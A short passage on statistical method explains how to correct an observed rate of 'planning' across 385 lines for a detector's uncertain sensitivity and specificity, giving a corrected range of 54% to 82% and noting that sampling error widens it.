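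Since none of these substitutes gives exact error rates, the team can calculate the corrected rate for a range of plausible values. If it finds planning on 50% of lines and thinks the sensitivity is between 60% and 80% and the specificity between 85% and 95%, the corrected rate is between 54% and 82%. With 385 lines, sampling error would widen that range and bring its lower end below 50%.
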